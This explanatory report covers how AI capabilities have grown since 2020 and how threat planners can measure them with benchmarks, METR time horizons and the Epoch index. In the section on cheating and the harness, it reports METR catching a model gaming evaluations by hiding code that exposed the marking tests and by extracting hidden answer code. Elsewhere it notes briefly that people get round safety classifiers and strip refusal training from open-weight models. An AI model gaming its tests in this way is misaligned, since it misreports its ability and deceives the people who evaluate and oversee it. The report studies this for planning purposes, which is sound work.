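# How fast AI capabilities have grown since 2020, and how to plan for the threats that follow

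## Threat planning and the terms it needs

Threat planning means estimating who might attack an organisation, how and how soon, and then deciding what to build or buy to defend against it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this harder since 2020 because software that anyone can rent or download now does a growing number of tasks that used to require a trained specialist. To account for this growth, planners need some terms from risk analysis and defence planning, and a few from AI.

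### What a threat planner does

Planners in a defence ministry work years ahead because the ministry will keep the ships and aircraft it orders for decades. They gather intelligence on what foreign forces can do and turn it into requirements for equipment. Testers need the same intelligence when they try out the equipment. *Threat Representation*, guidance from the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), requires them to reproduce enemy systems and tactics well enough to make the results credible.

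A cyber agency works on a shorter timescale. Its analysts watch for new methods of intrusion and warn the people who can act on them. UK Government Security advises British public bodies on protecting their systems. It suggests briefing both the people who assess the risks and the senior leaders who choose the response, first when the assessment is ready and again after any significant change.

A bank's planner asks how a criminal might persuade a clerk to release a payment, and whether the checks on large transfers would stop it. A hospital's planner may most need to know how long the wards could keep treating patients if an attacker locked the records. Hospitals rarely have their own intelligence staff, so the planner relies mostly on published warnings and on what has happened to other hospitals.

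Threat planning usually produces a document. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Threat Profile Development Guide* (2026), a manual for energy companies, calls it a threat profile and defines it as a collection of scenarios that sets out the likely intent, capability and targets of the attackers who matter most. The guide includes three scenarios for an invented utility, Anywhere Gas and Electric. In the first, criminals use ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) against the equipment that distributes electricity. In the second, attackers flood the customers' payment website with traffic until it stops working. In the third, someone tampers with the gas network's controllers before the utility receives them. A company plans, develops, uses and then maintains its profile, and AI makes the last stage harder. The Department of Energy recommends updating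 a profile periodically and after defined triggers, such as a change in the company's systems or an event outside the company. The release of a much more capable AI model would be a reasonable trigger to add.

### Threat and risk

A threat is an actor with the capability, intent and opportunity to do harm. Capability covers money, skill and tools. Intent is the wish to do this particular harm, and opportunity is a way to reach the target. A former bank clerk with a grudge and a powerful hacking tool has capability and intent. If the bank has cancelled his passwords and its payment system is not connected to the internet, he lacks opportunity and so is not a threat to the bank for now.

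Organisations define these terms slightly differently. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, counts opportunity as part of capability. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2010) pairs capability with intent alone when it discusses the likelihood of terrorist attacks. Keeping opportunity separate is useful with AI because a new model can suddenly give someone skill without giving them access to a target, while a stolen password gives them access without adding skill.

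The actor is normally a person, a gang or a state. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, also considers whether AI systems could become autonomous enough to count as actors. Failing to supervise such a system would then create the threat as well as leave people vulnerable to it.

Risk is a wider notion than threat. DHS defines it as the potential for an unwanted outcome, which depends on how likely the outcome is and on what follows from it. Analysts commonly break it into threat, vulnerability (a weakness that lets an attack succeed) and consequence (the resulting harm). FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency-management agency, gives the usual formula:

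Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

To quantify this, an analyst has to express threat as the probability that someone attempts the attack, and vulnerability as the probability that an attempt succeeds. In a DHS example, someone attempts an attack on a facility with probability 0.05. The guards fail to stop it with probability 0.1, and the security equipment fails with probability 0.3. So an attempt succeeds 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time, and the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15%. A natural disaster could damage the same facility with probability 0.2. The attack only slightly raises the chance of damage, from 20% for the disaster alone to 20.12% for either cause.

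DHS calls the disaster a hazard, because nobody directs it at the facility. An attacker, unlike a storm, may well respond to extra guards by picking another door. The three components therefore influence one another, but multiplying them treats them as independent. For this reason, the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts the components as a way of thinking but rejects their simple product as a tool for calculating the risk of terrorism.

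Suppose, for illustration, that a new AI tool doubles every probability in the DHS case. More people try, and the guards and the equipment each fail twice as often. The chance of a successful attack becomes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2%, eight times the old figure. A planner who revised only the number of likely attackers would have expected it to double. The Federation of American Scientists thinks AI may affect threat, vulnerability and consequence at once, and it treats the formula as a heuristic. The formula works well as a checklist and tolerably for comparing two defences under the same assumptions.

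### Planning against a named enemy, and the alternative

For nearly four decades, starting under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in the 1960s, American planners chose the most demanding enemy they could foresee and designed their forces for one or two detailed scenarios of war against it. Paul Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), a monograph for the research organisation RAND, describes this as a shortcut that served reasonably well. The Soviet threat was so large and varied that forces fit to face it could do most other things too. After the Cold War, planners replaced the Soviet Union with Iraq and North Korea in their scenarios, with fixed warning times and fixed lists of enemy units. In Davis's account, they ended up treating these two illustrative wars as the ones the country would actually fight.

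Davis recommends capabilities-based planning, which means preparing under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. "Capability" has two standard meanings here that are easy to confuse. In Davis's sense it is what the defender's own forces can do, while in AI it is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

In one of his examples, the mission is to halt an invasion within 100 kilometres. An army that meets little opposition on the ground advances 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defender has between one day and two and a half. The command posts, reconnaissance and strike aircraft must therefore work almost from the first day, unless something slows the invader down. The calculation can be done without naming a country. The defender has to get past the enemy's air defences, but the method leaves open whether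 to do so by destroying them, using stealth aircraft or firing from beyond their range.

The US Department of Defense adopted the approach, as Bennett, Davis and colleagues (2003) noted in a RAND brief. People often contrast it with "threat-based planning", a label Davis thinks is misleading because planners of both schools study threats. Nobody, he argues, spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year insuring against abstract possibilities. He objects to relying on one or two fully detailed scenarios, and the National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) came to the same view.

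Fast technical change strengthens his case. A plan against a named adversary relies on an estimate of what that adversary can do, and the faster the technology changes, the sooner that estimate is out of date. The list of adversaries goes out of date too. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI may widen what people with limited technical ability can achieve, so next year's attacker may be somebody too unskilled to appear in this year's plan. A hospital that prepares for one known gang's usual way in is exposed when a different gang finds another. If the hospital can work without its electronic records for three days, it can keep treating patients during that time whether the cause is either gang or a flood in the server room.

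Preparing for a wide range of challenges can use up any budget, so planners have to choose what to fund. Davis illustrates this with an invented scorecard on which the existing force rates 5.0 out of 10. A package of small bombs raises the score to 6.2 for $50 million, while a large package of command and intelligence systems raises it to 7.0 for $2 billion. The bombs add far more per dollar, but planners still have to judge whether 6.2 is good enough.

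Planning without a named adversary is also less concrete. Davis concedes that serious planning needs specific scenarios, and that people worry more creatively about a war that looks real to them. Some defences also depend on knowing the enemy. A filter that recognises one gang's software needs samples of that software, and deterrence needs a known adversary. Davis's remedy is to use many scenarios. His illustrative list has fifteen, from a North Korean invasion to an attack on drug lords, and he uses them to broaden the planners' imagination before anyone sets a requirement. That seems right for AI too, with planners using named adversaries to test the plan rather than building the plan around them.

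### The AI terms

A language model is a program that predicts which piece of text comes next. It writes answers, summaries, translations and computer code by making this prediction repeatedly. Many current models also accept images and sound. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given date.

Training produces a model by showing a program an enormous number of examples and adjusting the program's internal numbers, known as parameters or weights, to improve its predictions. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and to solve problems whose answers a computer or a person can mark. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, but running the finished model takes far less computing power.

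An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take many steps towards a goal by itself. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. A model may do much better in one harness than in another, so a claim about what a model can do is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

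An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot see what users do with it or take it back, and users with some skill can alter it, including the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The release date of an open-weight model therefore matters to a planner, often more than the date when a company first demonstrated the same capability behind its own controls.

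A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The Federation of American Scientists warns against reading too much into the scores. Doing well in a law-school entrance exam does not show that a model can practise law, and answering questions about viruses correctly does not show that it can help someone do harmful work with them. Models can also succeed at a task and then fail at a nearly identical one.

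This kind of unreliability offers defenders only limited reassurance. If a tool breaks in on 30% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and failure carries no penalty, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Reliability matters more to the attacker when a failed attempt alerts the defender.

### The change since 2020

Military advice on AI takes a starting point somewhat earlier than 2020. According to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group's report from the Belfer Center, Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, used AI to recognise objects in surveillance data. General-purpose models came into military use later.

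| Field | 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Language models completed short texts and sometimes produced a few usable lines of code. | Agents write, run and correct whole programs over many steps, though people still need to check the result. |
| Video | Forgers mostly altered existing footage, for instance by swapping one face for another. | A written description is enough to produce a short clip that many viewers take for real. |
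| Robots | Most working robots repeated movements that an engineer had programmed. | Some robots turn camera images and a spoken instruction into movements, with uneven success in unfamiliar places. |
| Military advice | Software picked out objects in images for human analysts to assess. | Software combines intelligence from many sources, proposes targets and helps staffs to draft plans. |

### From the record to a decision

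Turning this change into a plan takes five steps.

1. Measure. The planner chooses a quantity that tracks the worrying capability. For software one candidate is the time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.
2. Read the record. This means collecting past values of that quantity, with their dates and the conditions of each test.
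3. Project. The planner extends the record to a future date, as a range rather than a single line.
4. Add the access lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability to a given hostile actor. A state with its own laboratories may wait very little. A gang may have to wait for an open-weight model.
5. Compare the result with the lead time, the time a defence takes from the decision to build it until it works.

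Many defences take years to put in place because an organisation has to find the money, hold a tender, install the equipment and retrain its staff. Some AI capabilities, however, double in months. A quantity that doubles every six months is sixteen times larger after two years, so a defence designed against today's AI will face something quite different when it enters service.

The Federation of American Scientists uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting for firmer evidence. A government that acts early may lock in weak or misdirected measures, while one that waits may face harms that are hard to reverse. The think tank suggests asking whether the evidence that could change a proposal will arrive before the decision becomes hard to undo. When the capability doubles in months and the defence takes years, the evidence will often arrive too late, and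 the planner has to commit money based on a projection.

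## Choosing a measure of AI capability

To project AI capabilities, planners mostly choose among benchmark scores, the time horizons that the non-profit METR publishes, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. All three come from tests, and an attacker's job may be easier or harder than the test. A planner therefore has to know how each measure is produced before using it to estimate when a threat will arrive.

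### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model completes correctly. It allows a fair comparison of two models tested on the same tasks under the same conditions. But the percentage means little to someone who does not know how the tasks were chosen.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, present a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis on which the best model scores 12%. It covers eleven fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and software engineering. The firm wanted tasks at the edge of what the best models can do, so the score does not measure the share of work in those fields that AI can do. In finance and law, almost every model scores zero. A zero is about as uninformative as a perfect score, because a model could become much better at financial work and still fail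 every finance task in the benchmark.

GDPx scores also depend on what a model's developer allows, as well as what the model can do. Some developers add safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, and these sometimes interrupt the tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). Kan and colleagues say this lowers the overall scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They rate a different model, Muse Wonder Full, as clearly the best available for cyber work, and give it as an example of how much classifiers matter. The score with classifiers on is a fair guide to what an ordinary customer gets, but it understates what the model can do for someone who steals its weights or finds a way round the classifier.

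Percentages have no constant unit either. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that we can't tell whether AI progress is speeding up without a scale on which each point means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. He thinks AI has no such scale. This is a good objection to claims such as "twice as capable", but planners can avoid much of the problem by asking whether a model can do a particular harmful task at a stated success rate, and when one first could.

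### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines test scores to put models from different years on one scale. The scale has to account for how hard each test is, which a plain average would not do. Few models have taken every test, and 40% on a hard test may show more capability than 90% on an easy one. The scale can stay useful for longer than any single benchmark, because harder tests can replace those the best models have mastered.

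The index's drawback is that it combines several skills into one number. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks Astra first on the index with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A planner who worried about AI-written malware and watched only the top model on the index would have missed the model that scored higher in software engineering.

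An index point also has no everyday meaning. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb for converting points to time horizons: among the models METR has tested, a difference of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 should give it a software horizon about a third longer, but Fable is ahead on the software tests. The conversion is therefore useful for little more than a rough guess about a model METR has not tested.

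### How the time horizon works

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It chose this measure because, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. METR times people with suitable expertise on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. A horizon of five hours therefore refers to tasks that take a person five hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

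The curve is logistic, which means it falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (log₂ H − log₂ L)))

Here P is the probability of success, L the length of the task, H the 50% horizon and s the slope. If the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and P is one half. Doubling the task's length lowers the bracket by one.

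Two published points are enough to find the slope. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) gives METR's results for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Between 80% and 50%, the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, a drop of ln 4 = 1.386 in log-odds. Task length rises from 27 to 289 minutes, which is log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings. The slope is therefore 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third.

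A harmful task that would take a skilled programmer 16 hours, or 960 minutes, is log₂(960/289) = 1.73 doublings longer than the model's 289-minute horizon. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.70, so P = 1 / (1 + e^0.70) = 33%. An attacker using this model would have about a one-in-three chance of success, even though the task is more than three times as long as the horizon.

For shorter tasks, the same curve gives 90% success at about seven minutes and 95% at about two. Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of language models, complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are no data at 95% or 99%, so these figures depend entirely on the curve keeping its shape. His larger point is that a graph of 50% success does not show whether a model is reliable, and the drop from five hours to 27 minutes supports this.

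The human times are another weak point. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If those people all took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The growth rate would stay the same, so this objection weakens claims about what a model can do today more than claims about how fast models are improving.

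### Attackers who can retry and defenders who cannot

An attacker often needs to succeed only once. If each try at the 16-hour job has a 33% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For an attacker who can easily retry, the 50% horizon may therefore be the relevant figure, and even that may understate what the attacker can do.

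Suppose a hospital uses a model to fix ten security holes in its network, and an intruder needs only one to get in. If the model succeeds at each repair half the time, it fixes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per repair, it fixes all ten about 11% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. A defender should therefore use the 80% horizon or a stricter one, and should still have somebody check the repairs.

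Tries are seldom independent, though, because the model has the same gaps in knowledge each time. A 33% success rate on 16-hour tasks might mean that the model always completes a third of them and never completes the others, in which case retrying adds nothing. Or it might never complete half of them and complete the rest two times in three, in which case three tries raise the overall success rate to 48%. Without knowing which is true, a planner can only say that the success rate with three tries is between 33% and 70%.

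Attackers can reach the upper end of that range by rewording the instructions, switching to another model or moving on to another victim. A failed attempt may alert the target (see the previous section), but an intruder can rehearse on a private copy of the target's software, where nobody will notice the failures. Attackers also need to recognise when they have succeeded, which is easy when the aim is to open a locked system and much harder when it is to write a forged report that will fool an expert.

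### The series since GPT-4

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a regularly updated page of results. Its current version, Time Horizon 1.1, uses more tasks than the original suite of March 2025. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives rounded time horizons for models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. The value given below for Opus 4.5 comes from the original suite.

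| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | about 16 hours or more |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating |

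From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew about 180-fold in 35 months. The later values are much less certain than the earlier ones because the suite was close to saturation, where the best models solve nearly all the tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. If there are hardly any, a horizon of 10 hours fits the results almost as well as one of 50. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks, and that their human times are more often guesses than measurements. Timothy Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may have been a statistical artefact.

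The 80% figure is more reliable because it falls among shorter tasks, and the suite has more of those. Naam puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview. Marcus similarly told people who feared Mythos had "broken" the graph that a test requiring 80% success can still measure further improvement.

METR revised its tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, which concerns abilities that could speed up AI development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR still rates difficulty by human working time but has added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The new long tasks extend the top of the scale, but their human times are estimates. If a task rated at 100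 hours takes a person 50, any horizon that depends on it is twice as long as it should be.

Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but the bar is evidently lower than usefulness. In another new task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

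This fits Epoch AI's analysis of several measures, which found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so developers can train a model on millions of graded attempts. A planner should expect faster progress on harmful tasks whose results a computer can check than on tasks where success is a matter of opinion.

### Cheating and the harness

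Even a test with plenty of hard tasks can give several different results for one model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests used for marking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

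METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, but it also removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and the interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

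The lowest figure is sensible for ordinary purposes, since an employer who wants working software has no use for a program that passes the tests by cheating. A threat planner has reason to look at the cheating itself, because finding a flaw in a test environment and using it to get at hidden files is close to what an intruder does. But the 270-hour figure does not measure that skill, because it is based on how long humans take to do each task honestly. Someone worried about intrusion needs a time horizon measured on hacking tasks.

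The harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like puzzles in which the model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard harness and 99.9% in another. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the gap to whether the model keeps its reasoning between moves. The standard harness deletes that reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies compete on equal terms, while the other harness lets Astra keep it.

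The lower score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, but the higher score is a better guide to what a capable opponent could do with it, because an attacker would not choose to delete the model's memory. That opponent would need a harness of similar quality, though, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes this one as proprietary and closed to rival developers. Both harnesses ran the same closed puzzles, so even a score of 99.9% is weak evidence about work in the open world.

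### Naam's case that benchmarks overstate real work

In November 2026 Naam argued that charts like METR's badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He used success rates by task length that Google and OpenAI had published from records of their own staff's work. Google's covered a single period, while OpenAI's were monthly. From these he calculated 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. The horizons he inferred from benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also said the gap was widening.

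The logistic formula allows a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks, the slope is 0.46 per doubling of task length, close to the 0.41 for Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon is then a little over two hours, and the 80% horizon is about 17 minutes, very near Naam's figure. The October agents would succeed at the 16-hour job about 22% of the time, while Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 33% of the time at that length on METR's tasks.

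The same calculation supports Naam's claim about slow growth less well. In March the two success rates were 23% and 13%. Between March and October, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17, but the 50% horizon rose from under an hour to more than two hours. A curve based on two data points is crude, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, someone planning against attackers who can try many times would see rapid progress in the records Naam uses to show slow progress.

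METR concedes much of what Witkin says. In 2025 it wrote that the link between its measure and real-world impact was unclear, and that models at the time could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. Witkin quotes a list from METR's original paper of how its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a mistake. METR also bases its times on how long a generally skilled programmer takes. A specialist who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges, and the companies' estimates are closer to the specialist's time.

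That tenfold difference explains much of the gap but leaves a factor of three or four. Some of the remainder may come from Naam's method, because he estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch index instead of using horizons that METR had measured. Comparing the company data with the four hours he gives for Mythos Preview shrinks the gaps to factors of about 15 for OpenAI and 27 for Google, although that model is older and comes from another company.

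The company records have faults too. Researchers probably give their agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved. The averages also combine very different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Companies also decide what outsiders see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

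Naam is nonetheless right that nobody should read METR's chart as a record of what AI does at work, and a separate test supports him. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Attackers, however, do not need to meet an employer's standard. A criminal's program can be ugly and impossible to maintain if it runs once. Breaking into a server also gives a clear signal of success, as METR's tasks do, so the benchmark may be a fair guide to how well models can do it. Winning an official's trust over several months is more like the office work on which models still fall short, so the benchmark probably overstates their ability to do that.

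### A rule for choosing

Choosing a measure starts with a written description of the harmful job. It should cover what the attacker has to do, how long the job would take a skilled person, how many tries the attacker gets, and how he would know that it had worked.

- If a computer could check the result, use a time horizon from tasks of the same kind, in the best harness this attacker could plausibly obtain. Take the 50% figure if he can fail unnoticed and try again, and the 80% figure if one failure would end the attempt.
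- For any tool the defence relies on, use 80% or higher.
- If success depends on judgment or on other people's reactions, use records of real work. Where none exist, divide the benchmark horizon by ten and then by forty, and plan for both results. The divisors are crude: ten is the allowance for a specialist's speed, and forty is roughly Naam's larger gap.
- Use the Epoch index to compare models in general, or to make a rough guess about one that METR has not tested.

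A capability figure should come with its date, the version of the test, the harness, the treatment of cheating and the confidence interval. When the best models solve nearly every task, the figure is only a minimum, and a harder test is needed.

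## Software writing, from single functions to whole projects

In 2021 the best code-writing model could write short functions from a description, but its first attempt usually failed. Five years later one engineer supervised dozens of agents as they translated a program of more than half a million lines into another programming language. AI developers made this progress by training models on public code, rewarding them for passing tests, giving them more time to reason and letting them run the code they wrote. The number of finished programs has grown much less than the amount of code, because writing code is only one stage in producing software.

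### Codex and pass@k

OpenAI made Codex by training a GPT language model further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems they wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published problems. Each problem describes a function, such as one that adds 1 to every number in a list. A solution counts as correct if it passes unit tests, which are small programs that run the function and compare its output with the right answer.

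GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier general model, solved none of the problems. Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem, and 70.2% with a hundred attempts per problem, only one of which had to succeed.

Researchers call this measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the c programs that passed, and averaged this expression over all the problems:

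pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k contains only failures. Suppose one of five programs passes and k is two. Six of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 40%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)² gives 36%, which is too low because it allows drawing the same failure twice.

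Codex left about 30% of HumanEval problems unsolved after a hundred attempts at each, because the problems varied enormously in difficulty. If every attempt had had a 28.8% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. In three examples from Chen et al., a single attempt succeeds 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. Even at 0.5%, a hundred attempts have about a 39% chance of producing at least one success.

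The hundred-attempt score also applies only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems at the first attempt, and 77.5% when the researchers used the unit tests to choose from a hundred attempts. When they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest probability, it solved only 44.5%. Most of the benefit of retrying therefore depended on having a reliable check.

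Within about two years of Codex, anyone could download an open-weight model that beat it on its own test. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a small version of one such model, Code Llama, at 33.5% with one attempt.

### AlphaCode and programming contests

Entrants in a programming contest have to devise a method and write a program that runs within a time limit and passes hidden tests. DeepMind's AlphaCode generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports AlphaCode's results in simulated entries to ten contests on the Codeforces website, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle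 of the field.

Li and colleagues also found that the tests in existing collections of contest problems were so weak that between 30% and 60% of the solutions that passed were wrong. They generated more tests, which reduced this share to 4%. Older scores from benchmarks with weak tests may therefore overstate what a model could do.

### SWE-bench and its faults

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing programs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from that work. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before adding it to a project. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported problem, came with suitable tests and ran without errors.

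For each task, the model gets a problem report averaging 195 words and a codebase averaging 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The developers' own patches changed 33 lines on average. The model's patch succeeds only if the changed code passes all the tests, including at least one that the original code failed and a median of 51 others that check whether the rest of the program still works.

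The best model in October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It could not explore the codebase or run anything. A search program chose which files to show it, and at one common setting the search missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. Claude 2 solved 4.8% when the researchers supplied the files that the developers had edited, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the lines around each edit. Finding the right place was therefore a minor part of the difficulty, since Claude 2 usually failed to write the repair even when given the faulty lines.

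Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. OpenAI had people check the tasks and published 500 sound ones as SWE-bench Verified. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, lists the flaws this was meant to fix, including vague task descriptions and tests so specific that they rejected correct solutions. The contest collections had the opposite problem of accepting wrong programs, so scores based on tests can be too low or too high.

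Because the code is public, a model may also have seen the fix during training. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of 2023 and found little difference for most models, but GPT-4 did worse on the newer ones. They ran GPT-4 on only a quarter of the tasks, so this is weak evidence of memorisation. The risk grows as developers train new models on more recent code. Jimenez and colleagues' method can supply tasks from after a model's training date, and planners should give more weight to scores on those.

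### Training on tests and reasoning for longer

OpenAI's next large gains came from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Before answering, the model writes out its reasoning, where it can split the problem into parts, notice a mistake or try another approach. OpenAI found that its models improved both with more of this training and with more computing time to reason about each problem. OpenAI also trained its o1 model to run and correct its own code.

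The company measured the effect on simulated Codeforces contests from after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without this training | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training and a hand-designed way of choosing answers | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

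OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. For each problem, it wrote 10,000 candidate solutions and selected 50 to submit, the limit for human entrants. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. If allowed to submit all 10,000, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. It had therefore written solutions good enough for a gold medal but failed to select enough of them.

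The later o3 model scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions and a much simpler selection rule. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often checked its work by writing a second program that was slow but obviously correct and comparing the two outputs. It had learned this strategy without anyone designing it. In 2021, choosing among Codex's attempts still required tests from someone else, so planners should now worry more about attackers who have no ready-made tests.

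The training also helped the models repair real software. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 8.1 percentage points, o1 added 8.6 and o3 added another 22.8. These are OpenAI's results for its own models, and o3 also used much more computing power, so they don't isolate the effect of any single change.

Models also write software better when they have a better harness, meaning the tools, context and feedback available to them. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a controlled study in which researchers changed only the harness for the model GLM-5.1. Its success rate on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. Anyone who can write ordinary software can make this kind of improvement, including an attacker who can't train a model.

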